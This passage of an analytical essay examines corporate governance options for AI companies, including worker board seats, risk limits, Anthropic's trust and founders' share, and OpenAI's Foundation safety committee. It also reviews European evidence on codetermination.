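Nearly all of this evidence concerns directors whom shareholders elect and can remove. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that such directors favor the people who appoint and pay them, which is an argument for letting other groups appoint some directors. If employees had elected a third of the directors at the companies in the sale study, those directors would have had a reason to ask for job guarantees, and the employees could have noticed if they didn't. Supporters of worker seats can therefore accept all of these findings.

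Bebchuk and Tallarita anticipated this and briefly discussed boards elected by several constituencies. They asked how the seats would be divided among the groups and how a shifting mass of customers could choose a director. They doubted that a group's representative would stay loyal to it without some equivalent of the stock awards and contested elections that tie directors to shareholders. They added that a majority could outvote any one group's directors. These objections rest on reasoning alone, and they have much more force against a public seat than against employee seats, which German workers have filled by election for decades.

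Even employees' control over their directors has limits. German worker directors must keep the board's discussions secret, so their voters may never learn how they voted on a dangerous product. A mixed board also leaves no single group able to hold the whole board accountable. Shareholders who elect a whole board can replace all of it after a disaster, but when three groups each elect a third, each group can remove only its own directors, who may have voted against the decision that led to the disaster.

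Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, raised a separate difficulty in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), and it applies fully to elected seats. He asked why investors own most large companies while workers, customers or farmers own others. Part of his answer was that some groups of owners find it harder to make decisions together. Investors mostly want a return on their money, so they have little to argue about. Worker-owned firms do best where the owners do similar jobs, as the partners in a law firm do. When owners want different things, they lose time and goodwill to politics, and a majority can choose what suits the voter in the middle even if it leaves the group as a whole worse off.

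Bebchuk and Tallarita likewise predict "deadlocks and friction" on a mixed board. German parity boards have kept functioning, but they have two sides rather than three, and a chair who can break ties. The effect of deadlock on safety depends on the decision before the board. Deadlock keeps a new product off the market if its release needs the board's approval, but leaves an existing product on sale if withdrawing it needs a board vote.

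### Twelve seats and one release

Suppose an AI company's board has twelve directors. Investors, employees and the public choose four each. The executives want to release a new model. Measured in some common unit, the release is worth +10 to investors and +4 to employees. To the public it brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost 12,000, which is an expected loss of 12. Here is what four different decision rules would do with the same facts:

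| Rule | Working | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each director votes for his or her own group | 8 votes to 4 | Release |
| Balancing, all groups weighted equally | 10 + 4 − 12 = +2 | Release |
| Balancing, the public weighted at 1.25 | 10 + 4 − 15 = −1 | No release |
| No plan may carry more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster | 1 in 1,000 is above the limit | No release |

The count would still be eight to four if the disaster would cost 12 million instead of 12,000, because votes aren't weighted by how much anyone stands to lose. The employees are Hansmann's voters in the middle, so whichever side they join wins.

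Real directors bargain, and then the size of each group's stake can affect the vote. The public's directors would sacrifice up to 12 to stop the release. Investors would sacrifice up to 10 to secure it, and the employees gain 4 from it anyway. So if both sides bid for the employees' votes, the release wins by 14 to 12, the same result as balancing with equal weights. But the public's directors have no money to offer, only their votes on other matters, such as pay.

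Under balancing, the board releases the model only if the weight it gives the public is below 14 divided by 12, or about 1.17. A board that sets the weight at 1.1 releases the model and one that sets it at 1.25 does not, yet both could truthfully announce that they had given public safety extra weight. An outsider who sees only the decision and the announcement cannot tell whether the directors chose a weight and followed it or made the decision first and then found a weight to fit it. Publishing the weight beforehand would help, but the directors could still adjust the other numbers. At a weight of 1.25, lowering the estimated chance of disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 1,250 changes the total from −1 to +2.

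A fixed limit on the probability of disaster does not depend on the first two numbers. If the investors' gain rose from 10 to 100, balancing at a weight of 1.25 would give +89, but the limit would still forbid the release. Jensen's objection does not directly apply here, because the directors still have only one thing to maximize. The limit narrows the plans they may choose from, just as a budget narrows what a shopper can buy without taking away the shopper's goal.

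The limit still implies a weight on the public's interests. Refusing a release worth 14 to avoid an expected loss of 12 implies that the public counts for at least 1.17 times as much as the others, and a larger forgone gain would imply a larger weight. But the company sets the limit before anyone knows how much money a particular release would bring, and outsiders can read it and notice if it changes. They still need an honest estimate of the probability. Independent specialists can compare the company's estimate with their own, but they can't measure how much the directors cared about the public.

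The limit also has to be hard for the board to change. If a simple majority can amend it, the eight directors who wanted the release can raise it to one in 500 and approve the model the same day.

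## The case for dedicated safety trustees

A limit on risk protects outsiders only if the people who want to exceed it cannot repeal it. One answer is to give control of the limit to a safety trustee, a person or body that can appoint directors or block decisions for the sake of safety and does not have to please investors or staff. Investors and employees could still bargain over pay and products, and the trustee would step in only when a plan threatened people outside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such arrangements, but they chose different people for the job and gave them different duties.

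### One job, no shares and a reserved power

A trustee whose only job is to keep the chance of disaster below a stated level is easier to judge than a director who represents several constituencies. If she approves a release, outsiders can ask what the limit was, who estimated the risk and whether the estimate fell within the limit, and she cannot defend her decision by pointing to benefits for staff.

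Outsiders can learn very little from a safety trustee's results about how well she is doing. Suppose one trustee leaves the yearly chance of disaster at one in a thousand, and another cuts it to one in ten thousand. The chance of no disaster in ten years is 99.0% under the first trustee and 99.9% under the second. Outsiders would have to judge how the trustees work, for instance whether they commission independent tests, publish their reasons and ever refuse anything.

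Unlike an employee with shares, a trustee on a fixed fee also gains nothing financially from a profitable launch that carries a small chance of ruin. Anthropic made a broader version of this argument when it announced its trust in 2023. It expects that the more a company affects outsiders, the less well the public is served by the usual rules that make directors answer to stockholders.

Trustees with no financial stake have one less reason to work hard. They usually have other jobs, and they lose no money if they skim the documents. They may also be too cautious, since they would take the blame for a disaster and get little credit for a medicine that arrived a year sooner. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe can accept some excess caution, but inattention would defeat the purpose of appointing them.

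On the twelve-seat board described earlier, the public's four directors could not stop a release that the eight investor and employee directors wanted. Requiring a trustee's consent would let the trustee block it. A trustee also doesn't need to be elected by the people they protect, which matters when many of the people at risk live in other countries or have not been born.

This argument is strongest for a trustee who can block a particular decision. It is weaker for one who can only choose the directors, because those directors must still agree with each other and with the trustee when they make the decision.

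### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as grandchildren who will inherit money, and they can sue if the trustees neglect them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that they used a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows. Its trustees pursue a stated purpose instead of serving particular beneficiaries. This suits a mission on behalf of humanity, since nobody has to list the people it covers. With no beneficiaries to sue, somebody else must be able to enforce the trust, and the agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The lawyers mention no such right for the public.

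The trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T. The share pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary stockholder matters. It lets the trustees elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the authorized seats, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public. The trustees at first chose one director out of five, and were to choose two and then three as time passed and the company raised more money.

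By October 2026 the board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred stockholders, who are mostly outside investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled three of its four seats with Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

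The trust has a board majority only while all its seats are filled. When one was empty, the chief executive could have broken a tie between the trust's three directors and the other three, provided he had no conflict of interest. The chair's casting vote under Germany's 1976 codetermination law works in much the same way.

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board picked the original trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as the directors of a nonprofit hospital often do. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but they make the decision. They serve one-year terms, so their colleagues decide each year whether to keep them. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

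Investors cannot pack a board whose members choose their own successors, but those members may come to resemble each other. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded an organization for research on AI alignment. In late October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four serving trustees were Bernanke, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the filing, judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism has some force, because trustees who cannot assess a risk estimate themselves must rely on someone who can, and the people who know most about a model usually work for the company.

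Morley and colleagues describe a right that should help with this, which lets the trustees ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic's safety policy has also called for the company to consult the trustees before changing the policy, and to send them reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before releasing it.

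If the trustees conclude from such a report that the model is too dangerous to release, they can tell the directors, but they cannot veto the release. If the board goes ahead anyway, they can dismiss the directors they elected and appoint others, and the new majority could then order the chief executive to stop the release, or replace him. This might take weeks, and a company can release a model in a day. The threat of dismissal may be enough to make directors listen, but it would be awkward to use against four people the trustees had chosen for their sound judgment.

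Press accounts sometimes credit the trust with more power. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The lawyers' account supports a right to advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, those actions include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The notice presumably gives the trustees time to act through their directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

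The trustees' mandate is also less simple than the general case for safety trustees implies. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they must use their powers to ensure that it "responsibly balances" stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who insisted on putting safety before everything else would exceed that instruction. The duty also has the weakness Jensen criticized, because nobody has published how much weight each interest should get.

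### The founders' share

Anthropic's plans for selling shares to the public also gave voting power to a group of its co-founders. Under the terms filed on 26 October 2026, a company owned by seven of them holds a single Class F share. That share has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. It pays nothing, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

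Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the seven founders vote the founders' share. They decide by majority, so four are enough. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. By his figures for the size of the company, any four founders together own roughly 6% of it and can win every general vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the public stockholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

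The founders may name successors in a confidential, ranked order (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Mann, whom Anthropic also often calls a co-founder, has no part in the vote.

The founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority apply to different elections, so they should not be added together. The trust picks four directors, and the founders can normally pick the other three. Investors who buy shares on the stock exchange can be outvoted on everything, so an impatient fund manager has little influence over the company.

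Whether this makes Anthropic safer depends on the founders. At the share sale price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave about $4 billion. They may well care more about catastrophe than outside investors do, and the arrangement lets them act on that concern. But nothing in the share's design ensures that they will, and the trust's designers thought freedom from financial interest important enough to require it of the trustees.

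The founders' votes cannot elect the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and the employees, who get limited votes through their own share class, can together overrule the trust. Anthropic has also said that large enough majorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Once the Class F share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?* Stockholders could then replace only about a third of the board in any one year. If someone not committed to the mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-purpose provisions. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Liddell and Narasimhan.

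Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add third-quarter results and new text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price for 980 million shares. It was selling about 956 million of them itself, which would raise some $79 billion before costs. Trading was due to begin the next day and the sale to close on 20 November.

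### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later put its commercial work into a company that the nonprofit controlled. Its first plan to turn that company into a public benefit corporation would have ended the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general oversee charities, so those of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have sued to stop the change. They used that power to negotiate 20 concessions by the end of October 2025.

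Under the new structure, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes all the directors of the public benefit corporation through a special class of shares. Anthropic's trust also holds a special class of shares, but its power covers only a majority of the board.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive it would have to check. In September, OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and gave it authority to delay releases. The terms agreed with Delaware kept this authority. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the committee may oversee and review the development of OpenAI's technology and can stop the release of a new product.

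That is a full reserved power. If the committee decides against a release, the corporation's directors cannot outvote it, and the committee does not have to replace any of them first. However, the committee consists of a few members of the Foundation's board, and most of that board may also sit on the corporation's board. A condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the corporation's board. If the Foundation had eight directors, six could still serve on both boards, and they would be deciding whether to remove themselves when they considered removing the corporation's directors.

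The Foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. It received about a quarter of the new corporation's shares, with Microsoft, employees and other investors holding the rest. Its directors cannot keep that money for themselves, but the Foundation can spend more on its charitable work when the shares rise. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not answer a request for details on how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His criticism concerns the nonprofit's record, and the Foundation could use its new powers differently.

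### What "only the mission" excludes

The most unusual of the 20 concessions is Item 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October. On safety and security matters, it allows the corporation's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. On other matters they must weigh both, like the directors of any public benefit corporation.

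This term is the closest existing example of a written overriding priority at a major AI company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls it the most important of the concessions, in part because of what it forbids directors to consider. In its earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group still regarded the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but thought it a substantial improvement on the original plan. The group therefore had good reason to look for loopholes, and it still accepted that this term was worth having.

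The twelve-seat example shows how the duty differs from balancing. The release was worth +10 to investors and +4 to employees, and it imposed an expected loss of 12 on the public. If Anthropic's directors weighted the groups equally, they would reach +2 and could release the model. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the gains to investors and employees, so they should refuse.

But the mission covers benefits as well as dangers. Suppose the same model would also bring the public better medicine and cheaper services worth 15. OpenAI's directors could then calculate a net value of +3 and release it, even though the chance of disaster would still be one in a thousand. A rule that no plan may carry more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster would still forbid the release. OpenAI's directors must leave profit out of the calculation, but their duty doesn't cap the risk they can accept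 if they sincerely believe that the benefit to humanity is larger.

A director who considers only the mission might still vote as a profit-seeking one would, because money can also be a means to the mission. The director could argue that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals, or needs revenue to pay for safety research, so a delay would harm humanity. People at AI companies often believe this. Anthropic, explaining its trust, wrote that its ability to do safety research depends on building frontier models, which commercial success helps to pay for.

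A further difficulty is deciding which matters count as safety and security, and the people whom the rule restrains will usually be the first to decide. Releasing a model known to help with cyberattacks plainly counts, but moving computing power from safety testing to a popular product might look like ordinary budgeting, and directors who treat it that way may weigh safety against other interests.

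Even so, the duty has some effect. An honest director who is worried about a release can tell colleagues that the revenue forecast is legally irrelevant, and a careless director who cites the forecast in the minutes as a reason for the release leaves evidence of a breach. Under Anthropic's duty, the same forecast is a proper consideration, and a director who ignored it completely would be failing to balance interests as the duty requires.

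The other advantage of OpenAI's terms is that a public official is party to them. California's attorney general signed the memorandum on behalf of the people of the state, and the Delaware terms entitle that state's attorney general to advance notice of significant changes in governance. The terms could still weaken. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

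Neither company has combined the stronger parts of the two designs. Anthropic's trustees own no shares and do not sit on the board they appoint, but they must balance safety against other interests. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety, but most of them may also sit on the body that is supposed to supervise them. A new design could combine the independence of Anthropic's trustees with the duty of OpenAI's directors, but it would still need a numerical limit.

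### Boards that can only advise

Many companies have set up advisory ethics boards, which are much weaker than dedicated safety trustees. The company picks outside experts, shows them its plans and asks for recommendations, which it may ignore. Google announced such a board for AI in March 2019 and cancelled it just over a week later, after employees protested against one of its members.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its board longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine members of the board resigned, and Axon paused the project.

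The board influenced Axon only when the company was willing to take its advice or when public embarrassment over the resignations made it back down. But members can resign only once, and a company that expects embarrassment can appoint quieter people next time. An irreversible release, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, might also be complete before the embarrassment had any effect.

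Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has more power. Meta funds it through a separate trust and must follow its rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but need not follow its advice on general policy. An AI company that copied this division could let outsiders overrule it on one harmful chatbot answer while keeping the decision to release the chatbot for itself.

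Advisory boards need no change to a company's charter, and experts who would refuse the legal duties of a director may agree to give advice. They could also supply technical knowledge that a trustee lacks. But an advisory board alone leaves every decision with the people whose incentives caused the concern.

| Body | Who appoints its members | Who can remove them | What it can block | Balance or safety first |
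|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | The serving trustees, after consulting the company | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | No decision directly, but they can replace most of the board | Balance |
| Anthropic's trust-elected directors | The trustees | The trustees | Anything that needs a board majority, if all four seats are full and the four agree | Balance |
| Directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation | The OpenAI Foundation | Anything that needs a board majority | Only the mission on safety and security, balance on the rest |
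| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | The release of a new product | The mission, with no fixed limit on risk |
| A typical advisory ethics board | The company | The company | Nothing | Neither, since it only gives advice |

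## Do employee seats change what companies do?

Safety trustees have held power at AI companies for only a few years, too short a time to measure their effects. Workers have held board seats for much longer, and economists have studied whether companies with worker directors pay, invest and borrow differently. Almost all of this research deals with wages, profits and jobs. The research is relevant to AI companies because a proposal to give employees board seats assumes that the seats change decisions, and worker directors have the most obvious interest in decisions about pay and jobs.

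### Why a simple comparison misleads

Norwegian workers have a right to seats on the board once their company has at least 30 employees. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, linked records on about 1.5 million workers and 128,000 companies from 2004 to 2014, and followed people who changed jobs. Workers who moved from a company without worker directors to one that had them gained 4% in wages compared with former colleagues who moved to another company without them. Workers who moved the other way lost about 3%. Pay was also steadier at companies with worker directors. When a company's value added (its revenue minus the cost of its inputs) fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% at these companies and by 0.9% at the others.

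Board seats may not be the reason for those figures, because Norwegian companies with worker directors are also much larger and more unionized, and such companies pay more and protect wages better whoever sits on the board. When Blandhol and colleagues accounted for size and union membership, the advantage disappeared. They also found that wages don't jump at the company size where workers gain the right to board seats, although the share of companies with worker directors does. Wages also didn't change noticeably in the years after a company first seated worker directors. They concluded that workers gain from working at companies with worker directors but would not gain from a law that forced other companies to add the seats.

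The comparison around the size threshold is a quasi-experiment. Nobody has randomly assigned worker directors to companies, but a law with an arbitrary cutoff comes close. A company with 29 employees is much like one with 31, so if only the larger one must offer seats, any sizeable difference across many such pairs probably comes from the seats. This reasoning fails if companies choose their side of the cutoff, for instance by refusing to hire a thirtieth worker, so researchers check whether suspiciously many companies are just below it.

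*The Economic Effects of Co‑Determination on Labour Share, Innovation and Investment* (Scarpino, 2025) relies on a weaker comparison, using 2023 and 2024 accounts of medium-sized and large German companies. Companies with worker directors paid out more of their value added to employees, mainly outside manufacturing, and invested slightly more. There was no clear link with research and development spending, but only 362 yearly observations included that figure. The statistical model adjusts for the year and for whether the company is a manufacturer, but not for size, although German law mostly ties worker seats to size. The results could therefore reflect company size, as the first Norwegian figures did.

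### One third of the seats in Germany

The 10 August 1994 cutoff in the one-third law came from a last-minute compromise. The government wanted to exempt all stock corporations with up to 500 employees from having to give workers board seats, and the opposition wanted to keep the requirement. The compromise kept it for existing corporations and dropped it for those incorporated on or after that date.

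In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) used social security records through 2014 to compare 229 West German corporations that had incorporated within two years before or after that date. Founders had little chance to time their incorporation, and there is no sign in the records that they did. An older corporation cannot escape the duty by incorporating again. The rule did change boards. Among listed corporations with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29% of the seats in the older group and about 3% in the younger one. As a check, the economists also looked at limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed.

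Their best measure of pay is the premium a company pays after allowing for the kind of workers it employs. Estimates of how much worker seats raised it range from 0.4% to 2.3%, depending on the method, and none differs reliably from zero. The more precise methods rule out a gain above about 4%. A later overview, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), compares that ceiling with the 10 to 20% by which American union members typically out-earn comparable workers. Giving workers a third of the seats evidently does not raise pay as much as an American union does.

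The German evidence does not suggest that worker directors won a larger share of a shrinking company. Michael Jensen, whose objection to balancing several goals came up earlier, made a prediction of this kind with William Meckling in 1979. If investors expect workers to use their seats to claim part of what a new machine earns, they will not buy it, and in the end wages fall too. Economists call this a hold-up problem. In Germany, fixed assets such as buildings and equipment were roughly 55 to 80% higher per worker at the corporations with worker directors. That estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero, but a large fall is unlikely. Jäger and colleagues found no effect on profits, though most of the corporations were not listed, so the data contain no share prices or dividends. About half the corporations in each group were still in business after twenty years.

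Most of these corporations were small, and fewer than 7% of the younger ones ever reached 500 employees. In all of them, shareholders kept at least two thirds of the seats. The study provides strong evidence about that arrangement but little evidence about companies where employees can win a vote.

### A voice without a vote in Finland

Finland's 1991 law gave workers even less formal power. In companies with at least 150 employees, workers gained a right to representation and could negotiate its form with their employer. If the two failed to agree, workers could take a fifth of the seats on a body chosen by the company. Employers had asked for this flexibility. A 1992 Finnish survey found that about 70% of the companies with representation had put workers on the management team, where fewer than 2% of those representatives could vote.

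*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compares companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988, before the law, with companies that had 50 to 149. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the law. After 1991, the yearly share of workers who left for unemployment or otherwise stopped working fell by about 2.2 percentage points in the larger companies relative to the smaller ones, or roughly 13%. This understates the law's effect because some companies crossed the 150-employee threshold after 1988, and by 1991 only 64% of the larger group still had at least 150 employees. Adjusting for this raises the estimated reduction to 5.7 points.

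Output per worker rose by 6.7%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Wages rose by perhaps 2%, and profit margins did not change. Workers were no less likely to quit for another job, as they might have been if the law had made their jobs much better. The share of workers over 40 on long sickness leave did not change either, and that estimate is precise enough to rule out even a small improvement. Sickness leave is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring safety, and it concerns only the safety of staff.

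The fall in layoffs came during a deep recession, when unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%. Worker representatives who can see the accounts may find it easier to believe that a company is in trouble and to agree on alternatives to dismissals. This effect would come from shared information and would not require votes. But the same representatives reported little influence over other decisions. In 2020 Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 of them, a fifth of those contacted, and fewer than one in twenty thought they could influence strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One representative said in an interview that "everything comes already decided".

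### Older studies and whole countries

*What Does Codetermination Do?*, a research survey by Jäger and colleagues, cites a 2011 review by Conchon of 30 older studies of worker seats and company performance in Germany. Ten found a positive effect, eleven found none and nine found a negative one. Most of these studies relied on the kind of comparison that gave misleading results in Norway, so we can conclude little from the even split except that any effect was not large enough to be obvious.

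Even good comparisons between companies can miss a law's effects on the whole economy. If companies with worker directors compete for staff with companies that lack them, both may raise pay, leaving no difference between them. The survey therefore also covers ten reforms in a group of 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. For each reform, the economists built a comparison from countries that had made no such change within ten years, weighted so that the mix resembled the reforming country beforehand in growth, wages and investment. Over the following ten years, they found no significant change in wage growth, productivity growth, investment, income per head, the share of national income that goes to labor or the share that goes to the bottom 90% of earners. Strikes did not become less common either.

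These country-level results are much less certain than those from the 1994 cutoff. There were only ten reforms, governments often passed them in a crisis alongside other laws, and most of them extended arrangements that already existed. The country-level results mainly make it less likely that the company studies have missed a large effect.

The newest evidence comes from France, which introduced worker directors at large companies in 2015. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke studied that reform in 2025, and Jäger and Schoefer report that the results resemble those from Germany and Finland, although employers and workers get on much worse in France.

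### Parity and the share price

Fewer studies deal with companies where employees have half the seats, and the best-known result is unfavorable. Gorton and Schmid's *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004) compared the market value of German companies with parity boards and those with one-third boards, using data from 1989 to 1993. An earlier version, *Class Struggle Inside the Firm* (2002), estimated a 26% discount on parity companies. Gorton and Schmid argued that employees use the extra seats to move some of the company's surplus to themselves, and may also want the company to pursue a different objective.

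A company can have a lower share price without producing less. If employees keep jobs that shareholders would have cut, the shareholders lose and the employees gain. The lower share price is still the most encouraging result in the literature for anyone who hopes that employee seats can redirect a company, because it suggests that giving employees half the seats changes what a company does enough for investors to notice.

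That estimate may be wrong. Two other studies that the survey cites, one of them based on court rulings about individual companies, found no effect on market value. Jäger and colleagues also point out that if crossing the line of 2,000 employees cost a company a quarter of its market value, many owners would stop hiring at 1,999. Several studies have looked for a cluster of companies just under the line, and none has found one.

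That argument is weaker for parity, because owners can avoid parity without limiting their headcount, for example by choosing a legal form that the law does not cover. Sick's finding that many companies above the threshold have no parity board suggests that this is common. In surveys, executives also view parity less favorably than minority seats. In one, 71% of German executives opposed abolishing the mandatory minority seats. So the absence of a cluster is better evidence that owners lose little by giving employees a third of the seats than that they lose little by giving them half.

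### Borrowing, takeovers and layoffs

Some evidence from parity companies supports the claim that employees are more cautious than shareholders because they cannot spread their jobs over many companies. *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage* (Lin, Schmid and Xuan, 2016) compared companies on either side of the 2,000-employee line, and separately examined how borrowing changed when the law was introduced in 1976. By both methods, leverage, the extent to which a company finances itself with debt, was about 5 to 10% higher at companies with parity boards.

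Lin and colleagues attribute the parity companies' higher debt to greater trust from lenders. A bank that lends at a fixed rate gains nothing when a gamble pays off and loses its money when the company fails. An employee on a salary is in much the same position, so employee directors who resist gambles to protect themselves also protect the bank. Consistent with this, parity companies paid lower interest margins, borrowed for longer and accepted fewer conditions on their loans. They also made fewer but better acquisitions, and their profits and cash flows varied less.

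A test involving bank shareholders strengthens the explanation. Where a bank owned shares in the company and could protect its own interests, parity seats made no difference to borrowing. A tax reform in 2000 led German banks to sell many of their shareholdings. Afterwards, companies that had previously had a bank shareholder cut their debt if they lacked a parity board, but not if they had one. An older study of risk-taking after the 1976 law found effects in the same direction, but they were too weak to rely on.

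Kim, Maug and Schneider used German employment data from 1990 to 2008 to study layoffs at the same threshold during industry-wide downturns. According to the survey, workers at parity companies had more protection from layoffs and earned slightly lower wages in return. Lin and colleagues note that the protection went to skilled workers. The arrangement resembles insurance, with the lower wages as the premium. Shareholders can offer such a deal without giving employees board seats, but they might break it when a slump comes, and employees with half the seats are better placed to hold them to it.

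These are risks to jobs and to the company's ability to pay its debts. A company with steady profits may still carry a small chance of doing enormous damage, and the methods used here could not detect it. If researchers followed 500 companies for ten years, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing a catastrophe, they would expect five catastrophes. If worker seats halved the danger, they would expect two or three, a difference that luck alone could easily produce. Higher borrowing may even reduce caution about such risks, because shareholders with less of their own money invested have less to lose.

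The studies support the general idea that employees with enough votes steer a company away from gambles that threaten their own jobs. But employees may not see a launch as such a gamble if it would probably raise revenue and has a tiny chance of disaster.

### What a veto or a majority would change

Jäger and colleagues give three explanations for the small effects of worker seats, but do not claim to know which matters most. Each explanation gives a different reason to expect change, or little change, at an AI company that gave its employees a veto or a majority.

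**Too little authority.** Worker directors are nearly always a minority, so shareholders' directors can overrule them by voting together. Swedish managing directors told one researcher that worker directors took no part in discussions of strategy. Only 15% of Finnish representatives thought they had influence over pay, and 30% thought they could improve working conditions. Representatives in several countries said that managers consult them at length about layoffs but often go ahead anyway.

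If lack of power is the reason, stronger rights could have much larger effects, but Europe has few examples to estimate them from. An earlier version of the survey by Jäger and colleagues mentions proposals for a company with two chambers, one elected by shareholders and one by workers, where every decision must pass both. No country with codetermination has tried this. The closest case is the full parity that German coal and steel companies adopted in 1951. One study found that parity raised average wages in those industries by about 6% relative to others, but it used wage tables for whole industries, so some other change in coal and steel could explain the difference.

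German works councils can veto a dismissal they consider unwarranted, and the employer then has to persuade a labor court to allow it. Companies with works councils have fewer dismissals. This is again a simple comparison, but in a quasi-experiment, Finland's much weaker shop-floor representatives had no effect on how many workers left. Employees may have more influence through power over a specific decision than through a general right to vote when they can be outvoted.

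By analogy, an employee veto over the release of new models could make a large difference at an AI company, at least when staff wanted to use it. It would not let them order the company to withdraw a model already on sale or to hire more safety researchers. Employees who were only slightly worried about a release might also agree to it in exchange for a larger grant of shares.

A majority of board seats would let employees replace the executives and set the company's direction. The evidence on this comes from unusual companies. The survey cites research on worker-managed companies in Uruguay, which tended to put employment growth first. Lin and colleagues cite a study that found lower market values at companies under labor's control. In both cases the companies moved toward something their workers wanted. This evidence doesn't show whether a majority of AI staff would want slower releases,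 and their shares give many of them a reason not to.

**Many employees already have a say.** Many European managers consult staff whether or not the law requires it. In a 2013 survey, just under half of managers at companies without formal representation said workers had been directly involved in the most important recent decision. At companies with formal representation, 60% of managers said the representatives had been involved. In 2019, managers at companies without formal representation reported more worker influence over working conditions than managers at companies with it (65% against 45%). The two groups may mean different things by influence, and both are describing their own conduct.

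On this explanation, seats add little where managers already listen to staff, and could add more where they don't. Managers at some AI companies may already listen, since they depend on a few hundred researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. At such a company, a veto would matter only if management disagreed with staff and stopped listening to them. Until then, the company would look the same as one without a veto. A majority would add more, because executives would know that staff could dismiss them. The French results count somewhat against this explanation. If good relations made seats redundant elsewhere in Europe, seats should have had larger effects in France.

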